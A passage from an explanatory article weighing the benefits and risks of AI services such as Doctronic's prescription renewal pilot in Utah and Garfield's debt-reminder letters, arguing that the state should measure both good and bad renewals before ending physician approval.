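Supporters of these services answer such objections by pointing to people who now get no help. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas. Patients who can't get a renewal may simply stop taking their medication, and in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company attributes about 30% of that problem to difficulty getting a prescription. Garfield makes a similar case with the example of Young's brother-in-law, a self-employed plumber who usually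 wrote off unpaid bills because chasing them cost too much.

The argument is convincing for the £2 letter, since a business that would otherwise write off £500 loses little if the reminder is clumsy. It is also fairly convincing for acne. For renewals, it depends on the drug. Running out of blood pressure tablets for a fortnight is a real risk, but so is staying on a blood thinner after a doctor would have stopped it. Wider access increases both good and bad renewals, and the state needs to count both.

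Utah's state office has so far measured mainly the risks of Doctronic's service. In its early update, the office had only anecdotes about benefits, such as help in several languages and at any hour, and had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. Utah could therefore end physicians' approval of each renewal before it knows whether the service is getting medication to people who would otherwise have gone without.
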